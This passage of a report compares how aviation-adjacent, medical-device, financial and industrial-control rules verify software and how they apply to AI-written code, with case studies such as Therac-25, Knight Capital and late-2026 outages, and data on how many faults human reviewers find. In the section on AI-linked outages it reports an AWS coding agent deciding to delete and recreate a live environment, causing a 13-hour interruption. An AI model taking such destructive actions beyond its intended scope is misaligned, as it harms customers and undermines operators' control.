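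The rules are clearer for an agent that tests factory software than for one that writes it. FDA counts tools that automate such testing as supporting software, which companies must validate, usually with less effort. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reported that the agency had not addressed some concerns about validating certain kinds of software and tools.

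In another FDA example, a system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a delivery mistake is not a high risk, because that person should reject the wrong ones. If software does the checking, the same feature becomes high-risk and needs more assurance. FDA thus accepts less assurance when a person does the checking, but the example includes no estimate of how often that person would miss a mistake. A company could apply the same reasoning to an agent and cite its code reviewers to justify less testing.

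### The European route

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires companies to develop software according to the state of the art, including the principles of life-cycle development, risk management, verification and validation. A manufacturer can certify most of the lowest-risk devices itself. For the rest, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. An infusion pump is normally in class IIb, the second-highest of the regulation's risk classes, and so needs one. (These classes apply to whole devices and are separate from IEC 62304's A to C.)

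The notified body audits the quality system and examines technical documentation, which must describe how the company developed the software and summarise its verification and validation results. For class IIb devices, it generally examines the documentation for a sample from each group of similar products. It then audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An auditor may ask to see a code review record, but the regulation doesn't require the notified body to repeat the review.

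According to the Johner Institute, IEC 62304 represents the state of the art, even though the EU has not yet harmonised it under the regulation. If the standard were harmonised, a company that followed it could presume that it met the legal requirements the standard covers. Without harmonisation, the company has to show that it meets those requirements, although in practice auditors expect to see the documents the standard requires.

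### Who approves a design review?

Under medical device rules, a design review is a formal examination of a design at a planned stage. It is often a meeting, and participants don't have to read any code. ISO 13485 requires the review to include representatives of the functions involved in that stage, along with other specialists, and requires a record of who took part and when. It doesn't specify who must approve the result, so companies set that in their own procedures.

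FDA's previous regulation required at least one reviewer without direct responsibility for the design stage under review. ISO 13485 has no such wording. FDA considers the two sets of requirements broadly similar, so its inspectors may still look for an independent reviewer. The 2002 guidance also recommends one and describes self-validation as "extremely difficult". But guidance isn't binding, so as the rules are written, an engineer who prompted an agent to write the alarm code could verify that code and then help approve the design.

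In Europe, each manufacturer must also appoint a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that the company checks devices properly before release. This person, like anyone else who signs off on a release, may see only the reviewers' records.

### Guidance on AI concerns the device

As of early December 2026, FDA, the IEC committee and the notified bodies do not appear to have published requirements specifically for device code written by AI. FDA has published much more about devices that contain AI. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and took comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the discussion paper grades risk by how strongly the AI directs its user or acts by itself, and by the consequences of a wrong output.

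The FDA worries that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the traditional way, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. That concern doesn't apply to the pump's alarm code, which testers can check the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Private firms have filled some of the gap. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) advises companies whose developers describe what they want and accept the generated code with little or no editing. StarFish Medical, a device design firm, instead tells its developers to discard any AI-written code they don't understand, even if it works. The rule is sensible but depends on developers knowing whether they understand the code.

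### The Therac-25 and a one-byte counter

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents from FDA documents, company correspondence and court records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a fault that someone reading the code could have found in a single line.

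Before treatment, the software had to check that the right equipment was in the beam's path. It skipped this check if a certain variable was zero. The program added 1 to the variable each time a setup routine ran, when the programmer should have set it to a fixed value such as 1. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In January 1987 the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, with the equipment in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86, and died that April.

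Unit verification should have caught this. IEC 62304 now lists memory overflow and boundary conditions among its class C criteria, and a test that ran the routine 256 times would have exposed the fault. But Leveson and Turner found that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had done little unit testing and had mostly tested the whole machine, which was poorly suited to finding the fault. If each button press landed on a random pass, a tester who put the equipment in the wrong position and pressed the button 100 times would still have had about a 68% chance of never seeing the failure.

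One person had written the Therac-25's software, and the manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had already reduced them. The machine also lacked the hardware interlocks that had protected patients on an earlier model. After the accident, the manufacturer changed the program to set the variable to a fixed nonzero value.

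## What do banks and exchanges have to check?

Financial rules mostly govern how a bank or exchange controls changes to its software and who is responsible for them. Regulators don't certify the software before a firm uses it, and they have no equivalent of aviation's software levels or the FDA's premarket submission. A bank can usually install a new version of its payment system without showing the code to anyone outside. European law doesn't let the author of a change at a bank help approve it, though the medical device rules may allow this.

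### Separating the author from the approver

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, trading venues and most other financial firms. Its detailed software requirements are in a set of technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024).

Suppose a bank holds transfers above €10,000 for a fraud check and decides to lower the limit to €5,000. Under the standards, it must document the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome of the change, test the change, and plan how to reverse it if it fails. The amount of testing should match how critical the system is, but the standards set no grades or coverage targets. In an emergency, the bank may install a fix and complete the assessment and approval afterwards.

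The people who approve the change must be independent of those who request and implement it. The European Commission says this prevents conflicts of interest and helps ensure an objective evaluation. An engineer who prompts a coding agent to edit the limit is at least requesting the change, so someone else has to approve it.

But the approver doesn't have to read the code. A separate article requires "source code reviews covering both static and dynamic testing", which means checking the code both without running it and while it runs. The article doesn't specify who must do the review, and software tools can do much of this testing. A bank could apparently comply by having the engineer run the tools and a manager approve the change based on the results.

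Separation also depends on knowing who did what. The standards call for firms to restrict shared accounts and keep users identifiable, but an agent working through an engineer's account may leave only the engineer's name in the log. If the approver also relies on an agent, the log could show two independent people even though two copies of the same model did most of the work.

The development rules also cover software that staff build outside the IT department, in proportion to its risk. They therefore apply when an analyst asks a chatbot for a bond-pricing program, even if the analyst isn't a programmer.

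### Rules for trading software

Trading rules focus more on limiting the damage from faulty software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. Each broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

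The rule doesn't require brokers to have anyone read source code. A limit on orders works regardless of who wrote the faulty program, so it is a useful safeguard against errors in AI-written code. But the limit is also software, which an AI agent may someday edit.

In 2014 the SEC adopted another rule, Regulation SCI, for exchanges and the clearing houses that settle trades. They must keep their development and testing methods up to date, report material system changes to the SEC every quarter, and have objective, experienced staff review their systems each year. They must also notify the SEC promptly of serious failures. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary brokers.

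The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are more specific about testing. Before deploying or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and have a person designated by senior management authorise its use. The firm must then limit the algorithm's initial trading, for example by capping the value of its orders. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

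### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made trades that cost it more than $460 million, after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

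The problem began years earlier. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

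In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

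At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It received 212 customer orders and kept sending out smaller orders long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and short positions of $3.15 billion in others.

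Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alarms, so the person watching had to know the limit already. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

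Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What a code reviewer could have seen

A reviewer would probably have approved the 2012 change, which removed a dead feature and added a new one that worked on the seven servers that received it. The problem on the eighth server wasn't visible in the code because the new code never reached that server.

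The reused flag was the only clue in the change itself. Only a reviewer who knew both the program and Knight's plan to update its servers in stages could have thought to ask what the flag would do on a server still running the old version. That question could have led Knight to choose a new flag, which the old code would presumably have ignored.

A reviewer had a better chance of finding the fault in 2005, when Knight moved the counter. A reviewer of that change should have asked whether anything could still call Power Peg, but might not have bothered to trace it because Knight had stopped using the feature two years earlier. The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg at the time could have revealed that the move had broken it.

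It also concluded that a simple double-check of the 2012 deployment could have prevented the losses. This check requires no understanding of the code, because a second technician or a short script only has to confirm that all eight servers hold the same files. If coding agents increase the number of changes a firm installs, such checks will matter more, and a script can repeat them without the lapses in attention that affect people.

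The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison could have exposed the runaway orders within moments, even before anyone knew the cause.

### Does model-risk guidance cover AI-written code?

Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a flawed quantitative model, such as one that estimates whether borrowers will repay. In the United States, this guidance mostly doesn't apply to coding agents or their output, even though the agents run on AI models.

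The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing their main 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and it excludes rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management.

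The guidance therefore doesn't cover the AI-written edit to the fraud limit or the agent that made it. It would cover a loan-default model, whether the agent or a person wrote the code. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published the UK counterpart, *SS1/23*, in 2023 and amended it in April 2026 (PRA, 2026). According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), *SS1/23* applies only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need.

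The UK definition of a model is broader because the PRA allows both the input and the output to be qualitative. A language model that turns a written requirement into code could arguably count as a model, so a cautious UK bank might treat its coding agent as one. The code the agent writes would usually fall outside the definition, but the PRA asks firms to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based software that materially affects business decisions.

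### What supervisors have said about AI coding tools

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has addressed the question most directly, in its non-binding guidance *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025). BaFin says that in principle the same rules apply to human-written and machine-generated code. It is specifically concerned that generated code might call AI functions the user doesn't know about. For example, a program for sorting customer complaints could send their text to an outside AI service. BaFin suggests static analysis to find such calls, and deeper checks of the code's quality and comprehensibility for extra assurance. An English summary, Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), also mentions hidden dependencies and vulnerabilities in AI-assisted code.

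In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined AI use at a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. APRA (2026) reported in April that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development were straining the institutions' controls over changes and releases. It expects "robust security testing" of AI-generated code. That should help with vulnerabilities, but a wrong fraud limit can pass a security test because it doesn't look like an attack.

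APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it generated code. This is a serious weakness because these teams are supposed to check whether the controls on changes work. APRA criticised firms for relying on samples and one-off checks too, but mainly for AI models whose behaviour changes over time.

US agencies have said less about coding tools specifically. The OCC regulates national banks, and its version of the April guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

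Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in October that three US regulators were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). None of the reported questions was about reviewing AI-written code. In an opinion article, Yadav (2026) argued that payment code can now change faster than anyone can check its reliability, and that banks need new methods of verification (*AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*).

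### Accountability and detection

Sign-off in finance serves partly to record who accepted responsibility for a change. Even if the approver can't read code, requiring sign-off makes it harder for one dishonest employee to slip in a change, and it gives investigators the name of the person who approved it. It may also lead executives to spend more on testing, since they will have to answer for failures. The SEC describes the chief executive's certification under the market access rule as a way of making senior management responsible for reviewing the controls.

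To detect a fault, an approver needs enough time and knowledge to recognise it, and some evidence that would reveal it. A manager who sees only a passing test result and the agent's own description of the change may sincerely accept responsibility without being able to detect a fault. An auditor can use the log to confirm that every change has an independent approver, but not to find out how many faulty changes those approvers let through.

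In its model-risk guidance, the Federal Reserve writes that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. DORA's change rules require independent approval but set no comparable test of how well the approver examined the change. Independence probably helps, since the approver has less reason to excuse a mistake, but it doesn't make up for failing to examine the change.

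In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the certification that the market access rule required. The document was supposed to state that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that the chief executive hadn't noticed the difference. Eight senior employees had signed certifications in a supporting report that contained a similar mistake. All of them believed that Knight was complying.

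In the reviews behind those signatures, Knight had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Its initial assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so it was poorly suited to finding missing ones. Staff disagreed about whether some later review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

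## What do power, rail and industrial control rules require?

Factories, railways and power stations work under two sets of rules. Safety rules govern how engineers build and check the software that prevents accidents, and they become stricter as the possible harm grows. Security rules mostly govern who may change a system and how well it must resist attack. Cloud and communications services also count as infrastructure now, but they face far fewer checks before releasing a new version.

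### Safety integrity levels

The main safety standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. The current edition dates from 2010. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they may fail. Suppose the pressure in a gas-fired boiler climbs dangerously about once every ten years, and a controller must then shut the fuel valve to prevent a burst. If the owner will accept one burst in 2,000 years, the controller may fail on at most one in 200 of those occasions, which puts this function at SIL 2.

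| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The middle column is for functions that act no more than about once a year, like the boiler's. The right-hand column is for functions in frequent or constant use, such as railway signalling.

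Engineers can estimate these rates for sensors and valves from records of how often such parts break. Software doesn't break in that way. If a programmer typed the wrong pressure limit, the controller will use that limit every time. As in aviation, testing can't demonstrate the lowest rates, because it would take thousands of years and engineers would have to start again after each change to the code.

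The standard therefore grades the methods of building and checking software. These are some of its recommendations for verification:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | high | high | high | high |
| Formal inspection | some | some | high | high |
| Analysis of control flow and data flow | some | high | high | high |
| Tests that run every statement | some | high | high | high |
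| Tests that take every branch | some | some | high | high |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | some | some | some | high |
| Mathematical proof | none | some | some | high |

"High" means highly recommended, and a team that skips such a technique has to justify this in writing. Formal inspection is based on the meetings that Michael Fagan described in 1976. A SIL 2 team could use a less formal walk-through of the boiler code instead.

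An annex to the standard also grades how rigorously a team applies each technique. At the lowest grade, the team may rely largely on its own judgement of whether the code is good enough. The highest grade calls for systematic reasoning, such as a proof. A reviewer's finding that nothing is wrong with the boiler code, based on reading it, is evidence nearer the lowest grade.

In a post on safety software, Analog Devices lists 16 properties that such software should have, including correctness, predictability and "simplicity and understandability". These properties are supposed to emerge from a process with more than 200 requirements, rather than from developers adding them one by one. Analog Devices ends the post by asking whether this will still be possible if AI generates the software.

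AI agents weaken some kinds of evidence more than others. When people write a design before the code, the design shows that somebody thought about the problem first. An agent can produce the design, the code and the links between them in one session, so a tidy set of documents is weaker evidence of care than it used to be. Test results and static analysis are less affected because they concern the code itself.

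### Who assesses the work

IEC 61508 also requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone examines the evidence and judges whether the system is safe enough. The assessor's minimum independence rises with the level:

- At SIL 1, an independent person can do it.
- At SIL 2, it takes an independent person or an independent department.
- At SIL 3, it takes an independent department or an independent organisation.
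- At SIL 4, only an independent organisation will do.

At the two middle levels, the stricter option applies when the team has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or new. A company using coding agents for the first time might count as using new technology, although the drafters probably meant technology in the product. The assessor judges the evidence as a whole and needn't read every line of code.

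### Where a coding assistant falls

The standard sorts development tools into three classes according to how they could harm the finished software:

- **T1** tools have no output that can end up in the running program. A text editor is the usual example.
- **T2** tools help with testing or verification. A faulty one can miss a defect but can't create one.
- **T3** tools produce output that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the running program. Compilers belong here.

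An assistant that writes the boiler code is most naturally T3, and one that only reviews the code or writes tests for it is T2. Because the definition of T3 includes indirect contributions, it is hard to argue that an assistant is just an elaborate text editor, even when a person accepts each suggestion. The argument is weaker still for an agent that edits a dozen files by itself.

A T3 tool needs documentation that clearly defines its behaviour, an assessment of how it could fail, and evidence that it behaves as documented. A company must qualify each new version but can reuse earlier evidence that still applies. A language model is hard to qualify for the same reasons as under aviation's DO-330, mainly because nobody can fully specify what it should do.

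If the evidence is missing, the standard still allows the team to use the tool, provided it has effective measures against failures that the tool's faults could cause. One example in the standard is generating the code in two different ways, so that the system can detect and control a fault that one tool introduced. Most teams using an AI assistant would probably verify its output instead, so most of the work would again fall to reviewers and testers.

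The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This refers to AI that runs inside the safety system, so it doesn't restrict a tool that writes code beforehand.

### Rail and nuclear versions

European railways use EN 50716, which replaced two earlier software standards in 2023. It keeps the four SILs and the three tool classes, and adds a grade called basic integrity for less critical software. It also defines roles, including designer, implementer, tester, verifier and validator. Above basic integrity, the person who writes a component shouldn't also test or verify it. People hold these roles, so a company could fill them correctly even if two engineers had the same agent write the signalling code and its tests.

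Nuclear plants have their own standards. IEC 61513 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to a plant's control systems, and IEC 60880 covers software for the functions most important to safety, such as shutting down the reactor. In the United States, federal quality rules require someone other than the original designer to check a safety design, though the checker may work for the same organisation.

Nuclear regulators also worry about common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several backups together. A reactor may have four computers that vote on whether to shut it down, which protects against one of them breaking. But if all four run the same program, a bug in it will affect all four. Designers can guard against this by adding a second shutdown system that is built differently. If the teams that designed the two systems used the same AI model, the systems might be less different than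 they looked.

### MISRA C and AI-written code

MISRA C is a set of rules for writing safer programs in C, a language common in cars and industrial controllers. It restricts language features that invite mistakes. It has long distinguished handwritten code from the output of conventional code generators, and it relaxes some rules for generated code because these generators work predictably and nobody needs to edit their output by hand.

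MISRA C:2025 apparently treats AI-written code like hand-written code, so it gets none of the exemptions for code from automatic generators. This makes sense because an AI assistant may write the same function differently each time. Applying the rules takes little effort, since analysis tools can check most of them automatically. But a program can follow every MISRA rule and still close a boiler's fuel valve at the wrong pressure.

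### Security and change control

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding rules for the high-voltage grid, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Before changing software on an important control system, a utility must authorise the change and work out which security controls it could weaken. Afterwards, it must confirm that those controls still work. The most important control centres must also test changes before installation where technically feasible. Where they can, utilities must verify who supplied software from outside suppliers and that nobody has altered it.

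These rules are closer to finance's change controls than to IEC 61508. They don't require anyone to read the source code or trace it to a requirement, so an update that miscalculated how much current a power line could carry might still comply.

IEC 62443-4-1 requires companies that make industrial control products to consider likely attacks during design, follow secure coding rules, review the code for security problems, and test it. The testers need some independence from the developers. The standard comes closer than the grid rules to requiring code review, but the reviewer is looking for weaknesses that an attacker could use.

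The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, but exempts some that have their own laws, such as medical devices and cars. Manufacturers have the same duties whether people or AI wrote the code. Since September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties begin in December 2027, when manufacturers must provide security updates and sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They can assess most products themselves, but an outside body must assess some higher-risk categories.

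### Cloud and communications services

Cloud services have no equivalent of a SIL, partly because losing e-mail for an hour rarely causes deaths. But hospitals, banks and utilities increasingly depend on these services. The EU's NIS2 directive requires large cloud and communications providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and its detailed rules for cloud firms include procedures for testing and documenting changes. No outside body has to approve a new version before release. In the United States, the rules for communications companies likewise focus on reporting outages after they happen.

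Two failures in November 2026 began with routine changes that got past existing safeguards. Later that month, Roda noted in *When nobody checks the work* that neither had been linked to AI.

The first disrupted Microsoft's e-mail and office services worldwide on 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the disruption to a hidden defect in Windows, in a configuration specific to the servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. Three conditions together exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers should have coped with all three at once.

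According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, the defect had arrived in a software change that Microsoft began installing in July. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because the laboratory had a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more processing cores. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding. A reviewer reading the July change would have needed to picture how it would behave under a load that the test laboratory didn't reproduce to catch the defect.

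The next day, the FAA halted departures across the United States. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that instability spread to 17 of the agency's 22 centres for controlling aircraft between airports, and that traffic didn't resume until 8:15 p.m.

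*Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports the preliminary findings that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. In October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on 13 November without realising that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network.

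L3Harris instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said years of testing had missed. Both accounts could be true, since a bad installation may have triggered an existing weakness. In either case, one site should not have been able to disrupt most of the country. Roda says a design weakness made this possible, because the FAA's backup communications run on the same network as the main ones.

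AI may have contributed indirectly to some other outages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks and the US National Security Agency had tied failures to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also reported that some of these patches were causing system failures. Flaws that attackers can exploit need to be fixed quickly, but that leaves less time to check the fixes.

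### Outages linked to AI tools

The best-documented cases come from Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, its cloud division, let a coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. This account comes from The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation based on four people familiar with the matter.

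Amazon confirmed a disruption to one service in one region but blamed human error in setting access permissions. It argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, GeekWire reported. That is probably correct, since tighter permissions would have stopped the agent, but the permissions don't explain why the agent deleted the environment. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review and staff training, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026).

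In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone removed the phrase before the staff meeting about the document.

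Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems let the error spread further than it should have.

Reports also differ on what Amazon then required. Fortune (2026) described an e-mail in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly called for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. These accounts are compatible if the two-review rule applied to every change, whether or not AI was used.

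In one of the two confirmed cases, an agent with too much access acted on a live system, and in the other, a person trusted an AI tool's advice. Neither case shows a reviewer approving faulty AI-written code that then caused an outage. Companies have little reason to publish such failures, and many don't record which code an AI wrote, so the lack of a clear public case is weak evidence that these failures are rare.

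Surveys suggest that AI-linked outages are common, but they are a poor guide to how common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% of whom said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging software and benefits from alarming answers. "Linked to" is also broad enough to include Amazon's outdated wiki. Above all, a large company may install thousands of changes in six months, so one incident is little evidence of the failure rate, or of whether human-written changes fail less often.

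### The four industries compared

Across all four industries, the safeguards for AI-written code are mostly the ones that already applied to human-written code.

| Industry | What someone must check | Who checks | Independence | Own rule for AI-written code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Requirements, design, code and test coverage, according to level | Manufacturer; then the authority or its delegates | Required for 33 of 71 objectives at level A and 5 of 26 at level D | No |
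| Medical devices | Requirements and system tests; also design and units in higher classes | Manufacturer; FDA or a notified body examines documents for many devices | IEC 62304 requires no separate verifier | No |
| Finance | Changes, tests and, for trading, limits on orders | The firm; supervisors can examine its controls | In the EU, approvers must be independent of those who request or implement a change | No binding rule; BaFin's guidance treats it like human-written code |
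| Power, rail and industrial control | For safety, methods and evidence according to SIL; for security, changes and vulnerabilities | Manufacturer or operator; a safety assessor under IEC 61508 | Assessor ranges from an independent person at SIL 1 to an outside organisation at SIL 4 | Not in IEC 61508; MISRA C:2025 apparently treats it like hand-written code |

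## How many defects do human code reviewers find?

None of the rules above sets a minimum share of faults that reviewers must find. In experiments on human-written code, a programmer who reads a few hundred lines typically finds about half of the ordinary faults. Reviewers often find a much smaller share of security faults unless they are asked to look for them.

### Fagan's inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an inspection by about four people: the program's designer, its coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably comes from another project. Each first studies the material alone, using checklists of common errors. They then meet, and one of them talks the group through the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. They don't discuss solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked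 best with one objective at a time. Whoever wrote the material then fixes the errors, and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

For operating systems and similar code, Fagan gave inspection rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He also advised stopping after two hours, because most teams then became worse at finding errors.

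Fagan measured an inspection's success as the share of the errors already in a product that it found. His best-known result comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' own testing found 8 more. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no others, so the inspections had caught 38 of 46, or 82%.

That figure comes from one program written by two programmers, and it combines inspections of the design with inspections of the code, so code inspections alone caught a smaller share. The total includes only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. In one systems programming case, the two kinds of inspection together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

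Fagan's yields may not apply to today's pull requests, whose reviewers usually read the changed lines alone and without an assigned role.

### Experiments with known faults

To measure what share of faults a reader catches, researchers need code whose faults they already know. Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987) used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 known faults in total. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. Each person checked three programs, using a different technique on each: reading the code and comparing it with the specification, running tests based on the specification, or running tests chosen to execute every statement.

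On average, participants found 50% of a program's faults, and 54% when they read the code. The professionals did best when reading, finding 16 percentage points more of the faults than when testing. Sessions averaged more than three hours across the techniques, so participants were not rushing. However, the code had no comments, which made it harder to read than most.

Readers found missing code about as often as they found wrong code, which is a strength of review. In 44% of the testing sessions that aimed to execute every statement, the tester found no missing code.

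In more recent experiments, volunteers review a mock pull request in their browser, without knowing that researchers have planted faults in it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues gave 106 people five files of 44 to 63 lines each. In one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were due a 10% discount, but the code gave level 2 no discount. A comment directly above the code stated the correct rule, yet only 52 people reported the fault. Another file lacked an instruction, so the program overcharged British customers for shipping. Fifty people found that fault, and 30 found neither.

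Detection rates vary more for security faults. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines that contained one of two vulnerabilities. Both came from failing to check what the user enters. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into an input, and 65% of those who received it found it. The other only let someone enter a negative amount, and 21% of those who received it found it. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still missed it.

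Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether such misses come from a lack of skill or from looking for other things. They gave 150 people a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's password to a log file when an error occurred, and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants received ordinary instructions, while others were asked to look for security issues. That request made a large difference, but adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even one tailored to the change.

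| Experiment | Fault | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Selby, code reading | Average over 34 faults | 54% |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Wrong discount at a boundary | 52 of 106 (49%) |
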